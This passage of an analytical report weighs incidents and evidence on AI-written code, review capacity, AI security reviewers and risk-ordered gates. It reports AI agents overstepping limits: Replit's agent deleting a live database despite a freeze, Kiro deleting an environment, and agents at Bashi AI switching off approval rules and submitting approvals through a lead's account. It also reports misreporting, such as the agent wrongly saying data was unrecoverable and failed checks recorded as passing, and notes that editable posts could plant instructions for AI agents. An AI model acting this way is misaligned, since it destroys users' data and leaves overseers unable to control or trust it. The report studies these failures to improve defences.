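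The flaw was worse than a leak because it also gave strangers write access. They could have edited any post and planted instructions for the AI agents that read the posts.

The team fixed the problem quickly but piecemeal. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the first fix came 83 minutes later. That fix left private messages readable until 00:13 and posts editable until 00:44. Wiz then found more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses, and the team closed them by 01:00. Wiz traces the problem to a single configuration setting, but it had to be correct for every table, and the team missed some tables three times while working with security specialists.

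Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw at about the same time, which suggests that a thief could have found it too. Wiz describes no theft, and Verizon would probably not count this as a breach.

Wiz says today's AI tools don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf. The Moltbook case shows only that one AI tool built a site without access rules and nobody noticed before launch. Wiz doesn't give the founder's prompts, so the founder may not have asked for security, and asking might have prevented the flaw, as it often did for the agents Andročec tested. Moltbook is still the clearest established case, because the authorship, the flaw and the missing control are all documented.

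### Applications that anyone can open

Larger collections of exposed applications appeared later in 2026, with less evidence about their causes. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers could reach 35,578 applications built with Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X, SpaceXSI and 30 other organisations. Because many websites are meant to be open to everyone, the relevant number is how many of the 35,578 held something private.

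In a scan, the Israeli security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly reachable assets, of which about 5,000 (about 1.3%) contained sensitive company information such as medical records and financial data, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (roughly, "AI mass-produces apps and lays mines as it goes"; wiwi, 2026). This share can't be compared with Lovable's 2.5%, because RedAccess counted only assets that were already open to the public, and looked for company data. The scan also covered the hosting company Netlify, where people publish many sites they wrote themselves.

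RedAccess's chief executive said the applications were public by default. If that is the main cause, the AI may have written exactly what the user asked for, and the user's mistake was to publish it without changing a setting. AI would then have contributed by letting people with no security training put a working application online in an afternoon. On the present evidence, AI's role in these cases is contributory.

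### Tea

People can leave storage open to the public without AI, and the breach of Tea is probably an example. Tea is an app where women share notes about men they date, and it topped Apple's US download chart in July 2025. That month hackers took about 72,000 images from it, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to prove who they were. The images were in an unprotected storage area on Firebase, Google's service for hosting app data.

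Many people blamed vibe coding for the Tea app's data leak. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) treats the allegation as part of the background to lawsuits against the company. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, disputes it in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*. He quotes Tea's explanation that the files dated from before February 2024 and that the company had never moved them to its newer system, and argues that nobody could have vibe-coded such an app so early.

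That is strong evidence against blaming vibe coding, but weaker evidence against blaming AI-written code in general. Copilot had been on sale since June 2022, and Barracuda's *Vibe coding and the Tea app breach* (2025) says the founder, who had no technical background, hired freelancers to build the original app. One of them could have accepted a suggestion from an AI tool, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Tea also lacked another ordinary control, because it stopped asking for identity documents in 2023 but kept the old ones. If the company had deleted the photographs, the open storage would have exposed far less.

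Tea's explanation covers only the first breach. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reports that a researcher found a way to read more than a million direct messages, some only a week old. Tea then said that somebody had accessed some direct messages, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody has published evidence about whether a person or AI wrote the direct-message part of the app.

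The first breach was wrongly blamed on vibe coding, and AI's role in the second is unknown. Of these open databases, the one with well-documented theft is also the one AI is least likely to have built. Willison reported that maps of Tea users, made from location data in the stolen photographs, were circulating online.

### Replit's agent and the live database

An agent can also cause damage without writing any faulty code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr says he repeated it in eleven warnings in capitals.

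Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and reports its explanation that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Neither is good evidence of what went wrong. A language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he then did himself.

Replit's system design is better evidence. SaaStr says the application used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent could therefore damage real records during development work, and the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. The system lacked a separate test database and permissions that would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent tried.

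Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". People have also deleted production data. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, accidentally deleted its live database while trying to fix a fault, and the company permanently lost about six hours of users' data.

Replit now gives each application separate development and production databases, and its documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an application, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to the production database. A person now has to publish the application for this to happen, but may not know that a table is missing.

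It is established that an AI agent caused this incident. Data was lost but there was no intruder, so the case is evidence about the risk of giving agents too much access, not about how many vulnerabilities they write.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer disruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had a similar but disputed incident in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

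Amazon blamed user error, saying that a role (a set of permissions) had been misconfigured. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

Both accounts could be true if Kiro had too much access and acted without approval. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times' sources don't claim that the permissions were correct. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which would have helped against deletions by either a person or an agent.

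The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial is about where it happened. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect its reputation, while the anonymous employees may have had grievances. AI's role remains disputed, though neither side says that Kiro wrote faulty code.

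### Amazon's shopping site

In the first week of March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents. The longest lasted about six hours and stopped people from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026).

The claim about AI comes from a briefing note that the Financial Times obtained, written for an internal Amazon meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* quotes the note's references to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and to AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

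Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one team's mistake to have too wide an effect.

That conclusion understates the tool's role. The tool gave wrong advice, and the engineer acted on it. Without AI, an engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page, but might also have seen signs that the page was out of date. A tool's answer can hide those signs. Amazon lacked reliable documentation and limits on how far one change could spread.

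Amazon's denial also concerns outages within about a week, while the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Even if Amazon is right about March, the note could be right about the earlier incidents, for which Amazon has given no breakdown.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Yet Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, announced "controlled friction" for changes to its most important parts. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on a conservative blog that relays a Business Insider report, says the measures covered about 335 systems for 90 days and that one outage involved Amazon's AI assistant, Q. If the new checks applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI wrote it, both statements are accurate.

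An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues relied on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression and doesn't describe a particular outage, but the practice would be a serious problem if it were common.

The disputed version also appears in an academic paper by Jost and colleagues, whose introduction describes an outage that led Amazon to call in senior engineers over "Gen-AI-assisted" changes but omits Amazon's denial. On the record, AI advice contributed to one of the incidents, and the claim that AI-written code caused any of them is disputed.

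### The AWS disruption of October 2025

Amazon's largest outage of the period has the weakest connection to AI. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a race condition, a flaw that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order.

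DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find it through DNS, the system that turns a name into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the right addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. That night, they failed in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then hit long delays.
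2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor put the newest one into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its old check, overwrote the newest plan for DynamoDB's main address with its own.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up plans that were many generations old, and deleted the one that was now in use.

This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state the automation could not repair. Engineers restored the DNS records in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had a backlog it couldn't clear, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation.

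The missing control was a second check at the time of the write, or a rule against deleting a plan in use. AWS calls the defect "latent", so it existed before that night, but doesn't say who wrote the code or when. The race condition explains the outage without AI, and people were writing race conditions long before AI wrote code. Hall (2026) warns in *AI code quality* that blaming every outage on a language model hides the mechanism that caused it.

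AWS's automation had also failed on a large scale before coding agents existed. In December 2021, an automatic task that added capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed part of AWS's internal network in the same region. The October outage belongs among the incidents wrongly blamed on AI, because there is no evidence that AI wrote the DNS code.

### When companies report their own AI incidents

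Surveys seem to avoid the problem of picking individual cases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, ran the survey in July and August 2026 among 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software.

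Three other companies have published similar results. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned a survey in March. heise's *AI code increasingly leads to production failures* describes one by CloudBees, which sells tools for building and releasing software. New Relic, which sells monitoring tools, published *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
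|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had an AI-related production incident; one in four had a complete outage caused by AI-generated code |
| CloudBees | More than 200 technology executives | 81% had problems after release related to AI-generated code |
| New Relic | 200 US technology decision-makers | 78% reported more incidents |

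Each sponsor sells something that a worried engineering leader might buy. This affects which questions go into a survey and which answers go into the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

A more basic problem is that the Undo, Qodo and CloudBees questions have no base rate. Suppose a large company has ten production incidents every six months, just as it did before AI, and AI now has a hand in 15% of its changes. If those changes are exactly as risky as the others, the chance that at least one of the ten incidents involves AI is

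1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

One would therefore expect a result of 81% at such companies even if AI made no difference to safety. The percentage would also rise as companies used AI for more of their work. Counting incidents per thousand changes, separately for changes made with and without AI, would avoid this problem, but a company would have to know which ones used AI.

New Relic asked respondents to compare incidents over time, but nobody checked their memories against records, and incidents can become more frequent because a company releases more software. New Relic also surveyed only people whose companies already use AI in software engineering, so there was no comparison group without it. The report's heading, "78% more incidents", could easily be misread as a 78% rise in incidents, but it means that 78% of respondents said incidents had increased, by an unstated amount. Most of them also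 rated AI-written code above human code at review, so either review misses the faults that matter or the extra incidents have another cause.

Respondents also have to decide what caused each incident. Researchers need days to do that even when they have the code, and a leader answering a questionnaire may rely on what colleagues said at the time. Qodo's survey took place while Amazon's outages were in the headlines. Qodo presents this as support for its numbers, but the coverage could equally have made respondents quicker to blame AI for their own outages.

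In Undo's survey, 79% of the leaders also said their releases were no faster than before AI. If they are right, faster releases can't explain most of the incidents they reported, although larger releases still could.

### Verdicts

| Case | What failed | Source of the fault | Missing control | Earlier human version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable, 2025 | Databases open to strangers | AI-built applications | Access rules | Missing permission checks, common by 2010 | Established; responsibility disputed |
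| Moltbook, January 2026 | Whole database open to read and write | AI, by the founder's account | Access rules; a check before launch | The same | Established |
| Grok-built apps and the RedAccess scan, 2026 | Private data in public applications | Probably publishing settings | Private by default | Open cloud storage | Contributory |
| Tea, first breach, July 2025 | Old image storage left open | An app that freelancers first built; tools unknown | Access rules; deletion of old data | Open cloud storage | Wrongly blamed |
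| Tea, second breach, July 2025 | Recent messages readable | Unknown | Access controls | Missing permission checks | Disputed |
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database deleted | An agent's command | Separate databases; narrower permissions | GitLab, 2017 | Established, as an action |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Service interrupted for 13 hours | Kiro, or the permissions it had | Narrower permissions; peer review | Deletions by people with too much access | Disputed |
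| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Four incidents in a week | AI advice in one; the rest unpublished | Current documentation; limits on each change | Engineers following outdated instructions | Contributory in one; AI-written code disputed |
| AWS, October 2025 | DNS records deleted | Automation; author unpublished | A second check before writing | Race conditions | Wrongly blamed |

Only Lovable and Moltbook are established cases of vulnerabilities in AI-built software. Researchers found both by examining AI-built sites, and most such cases will be found the same way. Breaches involving human-written code happen every day, but nobody publishes a list of them under that heading.

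Public databases of AI failures have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as "reportedly" the agent's work, because its entries are based on published reports. An identical deletion by a human engineer would not qualify, and one by an agent would be missing if the company didn't disclose it. Such a database can show that a kind of failure is possible and which control would have stopped it, but not how often it happens, because it doesn't count the applications that didn't fail and nobody knows what share of the failures it includes.

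Press interest can badly distort AI's apparent share of incidents. Suppose journalists report one in ten incidents that involve AI but only one in 100 of the others. If they publish ten stories of each kind, readers will conclude that AI is behind half of all incidents. The stories would represent 100 incidents with AI and 1,000 without, so AI's share would be about 9%. If AI wrote a third of the code in this example, AI-written code would be failing less often than its share of the code would predict.

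## What review and testing catch, and when they stop working

In nearly every case in the verdicts table, an ordinary control was missing, such as an access rule or a second approval. The harm from AI-written code therefore depends partly on what such controls can catch and whether they still work when a team puts several times as much code through them.

### What each check can find

A colleague who reads a change can judge things that no tool can, such as whether one patient should be able to see another's appointments. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up where agents contributed to about 84% of merged pull requests. Both engineers who reviewed code there said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff.

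Tests run the program and compare the result with what somebody expected. A test could catch the clinic's flaw by logging in as one patient, requesting another's record and checking that the site refuses. But someone has to think of that test, and most tests check only that the program works for honest users, as the clinic's site did.

Dependency scanning checks a project's third-party components against lists of published vulnerabilities, so it would catch the outdated components that Andročec's agents installed along with a password library. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys left in the code. It would have helped little at Moltbook, where the exposed key was meant to be public. A staged rollout, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, sends a release to a few users first.

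| Check | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by a colleague | Wrong assumptions about who may do what | Omissions outside the changed lines; anything in a change too long to read |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, such as user input inside a database query | Missing permission checks; settings outside the code |
| Tests | Faults in behaviour that somebody thought to test | Everything else |
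| Dependency scanning | Components with published vulnerabilities | Flaws in the project's own code |
| Secret scanning | Keys and passwords in the code | What a key allows its holder to do |
| Staged rollout | Crashes, errors and slowdowns | Flaws that break nothing visible, such as an open table |

### What review achieved before AI

In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh and colleagues studied how code review related to post-release defects in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Review coverage (the share of changes reviewed), participation (how much reviewers engaged) and reviewers' knowledge of the code were all significantly linked to quality. Components tended to have more defects when authors approved their own changes or reviewers approved changes without discussion.

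Reviewing every change to a component did not guarantee that it would be free of defects. In one Qt release, reviewers had looked at every change to 222 of the 254 components that later showed defects. McIntosh's group found defects in about 18% of fully reviewed components and 23% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant in that release.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) examined whether code review was linked to fewer security bugs across a large sample of GitHub projects. It used a neural network to estimate how many of each project's reported issues were security bugs, and a regression to control for the project's size, age, popularity and number of contributors. Every 10 additional unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7% more security bugs and 3% more issues of all kinds. The model predicts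 about 18.5% more security bugs for a project with 100 more unreviewed pull requests. Projects with more line-by-line review comments had fewer issues overall, but Thompson found no such link for security bugs.

The security figures depend on the neural network's estimates. The data published in Thompson and Wagner's *Code review regression analysis of open source GitHub projects* also include estimates from a second model, which led to the same conclusions with smaller effects.

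An association like this could also arise because careful teams both review more and write safer code, so Thompson looked at projects that began reviewing partway through their history. Review seemed to reduce security issues in projects already prone to them, but the total number of issues rose. The total may have risen because people who start reading each other's code are likely to report more of the issues they find.

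Individual reviewers miss many flaws even when they have time. Thompson describes an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which people inspected a web application with known vulnerabilities. Nobody found them all, experience did not reliably help, and those who found more real flaws also tended to raise more false alarms.

### When there is more code than people can read

A common guideline is to review no more than about 200 changed lines an hour. Suppose each member of a five-person team spends two hours a day on review. The team can review 2,000 lines a day, which is also how much it writes. If there is one security flaw per 2,000 lines and reviewers catch 60% of flaws at this speed, the team writes one flaw a day and merges an average of 0.4 flaws a day.

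The team then adopts coding agents, and 6,000 lines arrive each day with the same number of flaws per line. Reading them properly would take 30 hours a day, or six hours per person. If the team still reviews for only ten hours a day and refuses to merge unread code, the queue grows by 4,000 lines a day. After ten working days, the 40,000 waiting lines would take another 20 days to read. Few managers would accept that, so the team has to change something else.

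| What the team does with 6,000 lines a day | Hours of reading | Flaws merged a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at the old speed | 30 | 1.2 |
| Reads everything three times as fast, and catches 30% of flaws | 10 | 2.1 |
| Reads 2,000 lines and merges the rest unread | 10 | 2.4 |
| Reads the riskiest 2,000 lines, which hold 80% of the flaws | 10 | 1.6 |
| Has an AI reviewer catch half the flaws first, then reads the riskiest 2,000 lines | 10 | 0.8 |

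Even if the team hired enough people to read everything at the old speed, it would merge three times as many flaws as before. Its checks would have to catch 87% of flaws instead of 60% for the team to merge no more than 0.4 a day. The last row also assumes that people and the AI reviewer miss different flaws, which may not be true.

A threefold rise in lines of code per developer is realistic. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that, in a year, lines per change merged by a person rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%. Together, that is about 3.1 times as many lines per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

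Several companies that sell tools for measuring software teams report the same pressure on review. In Faros's 2025 figures, summarised in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. Faros's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. From the lowest to the highest, median review time rose about fivefold, the average pull request grew by 51%, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review.

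Faros does not give the starting level for that last increase. If 10% of pull requests used to go unreviewed, a 31% rise in the share would bring it to about 13%. If the 31% is instead a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests, the share rose by only about 13%, because developers also merged 16% more pull requests overall. The comparison within each team removes fixed differences between companies, but a team's quarters of highest AI use probably came later, when other things had changed too.

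DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That 64% rise is smaller than the title suggests, and 72 lines is still a comfortable size to review. The problem is the largest changes. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* recommends staying below 300 lines and says AI-assisted work routinely exceeds that. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about one team, the average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817, the share of large ones rose from 13% to 33%, and the team caught fewer bugs. With data from only one team, we can't tell whether reviewers missed more bugs or there were fewer to find.

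Besides size, developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed the review burden on poor-quality changes, pressure to produce more, and submitters who did not take responsibility for their code. The paper cites a mid-sized company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review.

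The evidence from public projects is less alarming. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of AI agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the rate for people's pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were on average smaller than people's and merged negligibly sooner.

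However, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human ones had no independent reader. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. Their results and Faros's can both be right, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data. Faros's figures therefore mostly describe people at companies who write more code with AI help, while the GitHub figures describe agents whose work is visibly labelled.

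### Whether AI reviewers find real vulnerabilities

AI reviewers might be able to check the code that people don't have time to read. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into a widely used project, such as Firefox or OpenSSL. Each model saw the change, its commit message and the project's code, but no description of the flaw, and got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models tested, judged the explanations. An alternative judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings.

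The detection rate ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters of the flaws, with no significant difference between them. Opus took 1.4 minutes and cost about 44 cents per change on average. Progress has been quick. GPT-6 sol found 76% of the flaws, up from 56% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, with the same tools.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. A developer who followed up might notice the real flaw, or might fix the wrong thing and feel reassured. On average, the models found nearly three-quarters of memory errors but only about half of logic errors, such as missing permission checks.

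Adding more AI reviewers helped less than one might expect. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, the expected number, found by multiplying their miss rates, would have been less than one. The models came from five companies, so a team can't assume that one company's model will catch what another's overlooked.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who work at Airbnb, tested older models on flaws from the company's security tickets. The tickets came from outside researchers' reports, paid penetration tests and findings by Airbnb's engineers. In one test the model reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw, and in the other it searched the repository as it stood just before the fix.

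| Model | Found in the original pull request (40 cases) | Found in the repository (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 37% |

GPT-5.5's 52.5% rate is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 67%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests was significant. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 returned no findings without opening any files. Most of these were small changes, such as a one-line edit or a new setting, where a permission flaw is easy to hide. The rates are also low because Airbnb instructed the models not to report theoretical problems, so that developers would keep trusting the tool.

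All three models consistently missed errors in business rules, vulnerable third-party components, exposure of fields that only insiders should see, and dangerous input that passes through many services. An ordinary dependency scanner detects vulnerable components better than any of the models.

Both test sets contain only flaws that people and existing tools missed, so finding half of them is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer. But the sets leave out every flaw that human reviewers caught, so they can't show that AI reviewers are better than people.

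### Why testers also use the fixed version

A model that warned of a memory error in every C program would do well on a test made up only of vulnerable changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave each model a repaired version of every change. Models often wrote nearly identical findings for both versions, naming the same function and the same kind of flaw. Scoring by location alone would have counted about three in four reports on the repaired code as correct.

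No report on a repaired change counted as finding the removed flaw. This is only weakly reassuring, because a report counted only if the judge confirmed that the flaw was still in the code. The four leading models raised only 4% to 14% fewer findings after the repair. Yang and colleagues do not treat the findings on the repaired code as false alarms, because some may be real flaws elsewhere in the change.

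Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept a repository case only if a model could detect the flaw described in its ticket when given the code from just before the fix, but not the code from just after. They don't report a false-alarm rate either, because a finding without a ticket may be a real flaw that nobody has reported.

The missing false-alarm rate could decide whether an AI reviewer is useful, because developers could learn to ignore a reviewer that catches 75% of vulnerabilities if too few of its alarms are real. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes add a vulnerability and the reviewer catches 7.5 of them. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 990 changes, developers get about 205 alarms, and only one in 27 is real. If it wrongly flags 2%, more than one in four is real.

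*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should approve most changes, with human approval reserved for cases such as high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. The detection rates support having AI review every change. They give less support for removing people from ordinary changes, because someone has to recognise which changes are high-risk, and some of the flaws Opus 4.7 missed were in changes that looked harmless.

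### Automatic repair and written rules for agents

Checks can also run while the model is still writing. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built a pipeline that does this in stages:

1. A Claude model writes a short Python program.
2. Two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit, scan it, while a second model reviews it.
3. The pipeline adds examples of similar real flaws and advice on avoiding them.
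4. The first model repairs its program.
5. The same two tools scan the result.

Across 26 prompts, four Claude models and ten runs of each, findings per program fell by 42% when the model received only the reviewer's comments, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. However, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a new type of finding, so the second scan is essential. The 57% probably overstates the gain in security, because the model was fixing problems reported by the same scanners that scored the result. The pipeline checked that the repaired code was valid Python, but not that it still worked as intended.

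How much the scanners helped depended on how many findings a model's first drafts had. Opus 4.8 had the fewest, at 0.82 per program, and the scanners helped it cut them by 29%. Haiku 4.5 started at 2.03 and cut them by 69%. After repair, all four models averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 findings per program, which suggests that a scanning loop can make up for much of the difference between models on short tasks like these.

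Teams can also give agents standing instructions by committing a file of rules to the repository, for example that every new database table needs access rules. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, divided the projects that Agarwal, He and Vasilescu had studied according to whether they contained such files. These are the changes after adoption in projects where an agent was the first AI tool:

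| Change after adopting an agent | No committed rules or settings | Some committed rules or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

The projects with rules added more code and lost less quality, but the evidence is weak. Calculated from the published standard errors, the gap between the two groups is about 1.3 standard errors for complexity and 0.8 for warnings, so chance could explain either. The projects with rules were also better known, with a median of 174 stars against 55, and their maintainers may simply be more disciplined. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified each project as it stood in November 2025, so some projects may have added their rules after they began using the agent. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

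Rule files take little effort to write, so they are worth having even on this evidence. But complexity and warnings mostly measure how easy code is to maintain, and having a rule file doesn't ensure that its rules are followed. In the private company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined, teams had never modified 74% of the rule files after first committing them.

### Gates in order of risk

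A gate is a check that a change must pass before it moves on. Meta's system sends simpler changes through automatic checks and risky ones to human reviewers. A smaller team can similarly sort changes by what they affect. Changes to logins, permissions, payments, personal data, database structure or the gates themselves are high-risk, even if they are only a few lines long. The quick automatic gates should come first, so that people spend their time on what those gates can't check.

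| Order | Gate | Changes that must pass it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A size limit, such as 300 lines, and written rules for agents | All | Exceptions become routine; nobody has updated the rules since the first commit |
| 2 | Secret scanning, dependency scanning and static analysis | All | Developers wave alerts through without giving a reason |
| 3 | Tests, including one that tries to read another user's data | All that alter behaviour | The same agent wrote the code and the tests, and the tests still pass when someone removes the permission check |
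| 4 | AI security review | All | It misses flaws that the team plants, or developers close its comments unread |
| 5 | Review by a person who knows that part of the system | High-risk | Approvals arrive in seconds, or an agent submits them |
| 6 | Staged rollout with a quick way back | All that go live | Everyone has the release before anyone has looked at the first results |

An agent that misunderstands a task will write tests with the same misunderstanding. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* suggests asking the agent for a test that would have caught the bug it claims to fix. If it can't write one, the fix is incomplete or the agent has misunderstood the problem. Reviewers can apply the same idea to a permission check by deleting it and confirming that a test fails.

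At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours to read, so an approval after 30 seconds probably means nobody read the code. The reviewer may have read it earlier and approved it later, but that is unlikely to explain a long run of such approvals.

Approval records can also look sound when the review process has failed. At Bashi AI, 71 of 263 merges in October 2026 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each approval as the lead's own, so the records could not show whether the lead had made the decision. Agents had also switched off the approval rule for individual merges a few days earlier, and a script had recorded failed checks as passing. Manji recommends recording who made each decision separately from whose account submitted it, and denying agents' credentials access to the controls that govern them.

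A team can test all of these gates by sending through changes with deliberate flaws and counting how many get past each one. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri propose building such changes against real repositories without merging them, which would also avoid the need to trace each flaw to its origin. If the team mixes in harmless changes, it can also measure the false-alarm rate, which neither study of AI reviewers did.

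## Whether the findings carry over to critical systems

Most of the evidence on AI-written code comes from freelancers, short test tasks, small web applications and public GitHub projects. Banks, hospitals, power companies, airlines and the makers of widely used libraries work under different rules, often on much older code, so the flaw rates from those studies may not apply to them. The same kinds of mistake probably occur in these systems, since a model that omits a permission check on a booking site can omit one in a payment system. But the chance of someone catching the mistake and the harm if no one does are different.

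### What certified development checks

Companies that write software for aircraft usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American non-profit RTCA. It sorts software into five levels by what a failure could do to the aircraft. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D, where the effect would be minor. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Makers of medical devices follow IEC 62304, which sorts software into three classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, a non-serious injury, or serious injury or death. The higher classes require more documentation and testing.

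Both standards apply to code regardless of who or what wrote it. Under DO-178C, a team that skips a check because it trusts a tool must first show that the tool is reliable. That would be very hard for a language model, whose output varies from run to run. If the team instead performs every check it would perform on a person's code, it doesn't have to show that the model is reliable.

At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a valve should open if the pilot presses a switch, or if a maintenance panel sends the command while the aircraft is on the ground. Four tests can cover the three conditions in that decision. If a model omits the on-the-ground condition, three tests cover the other two, and coverage is still 100%. Testing will catch the flaw only if someone specified that the panel must not open the valve in flight and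 tested for it.

DO-178C makes teams write such requirements and derive tests from them, which is the best reason to expect fewer missing checks in certified software than on a vibe-coded site. Detailed requirements may also help the model. Code from Andročec's agents had about a third fewer scanner findings when the prompt listed the protections to use, and a certified project's requirements would cover many more.

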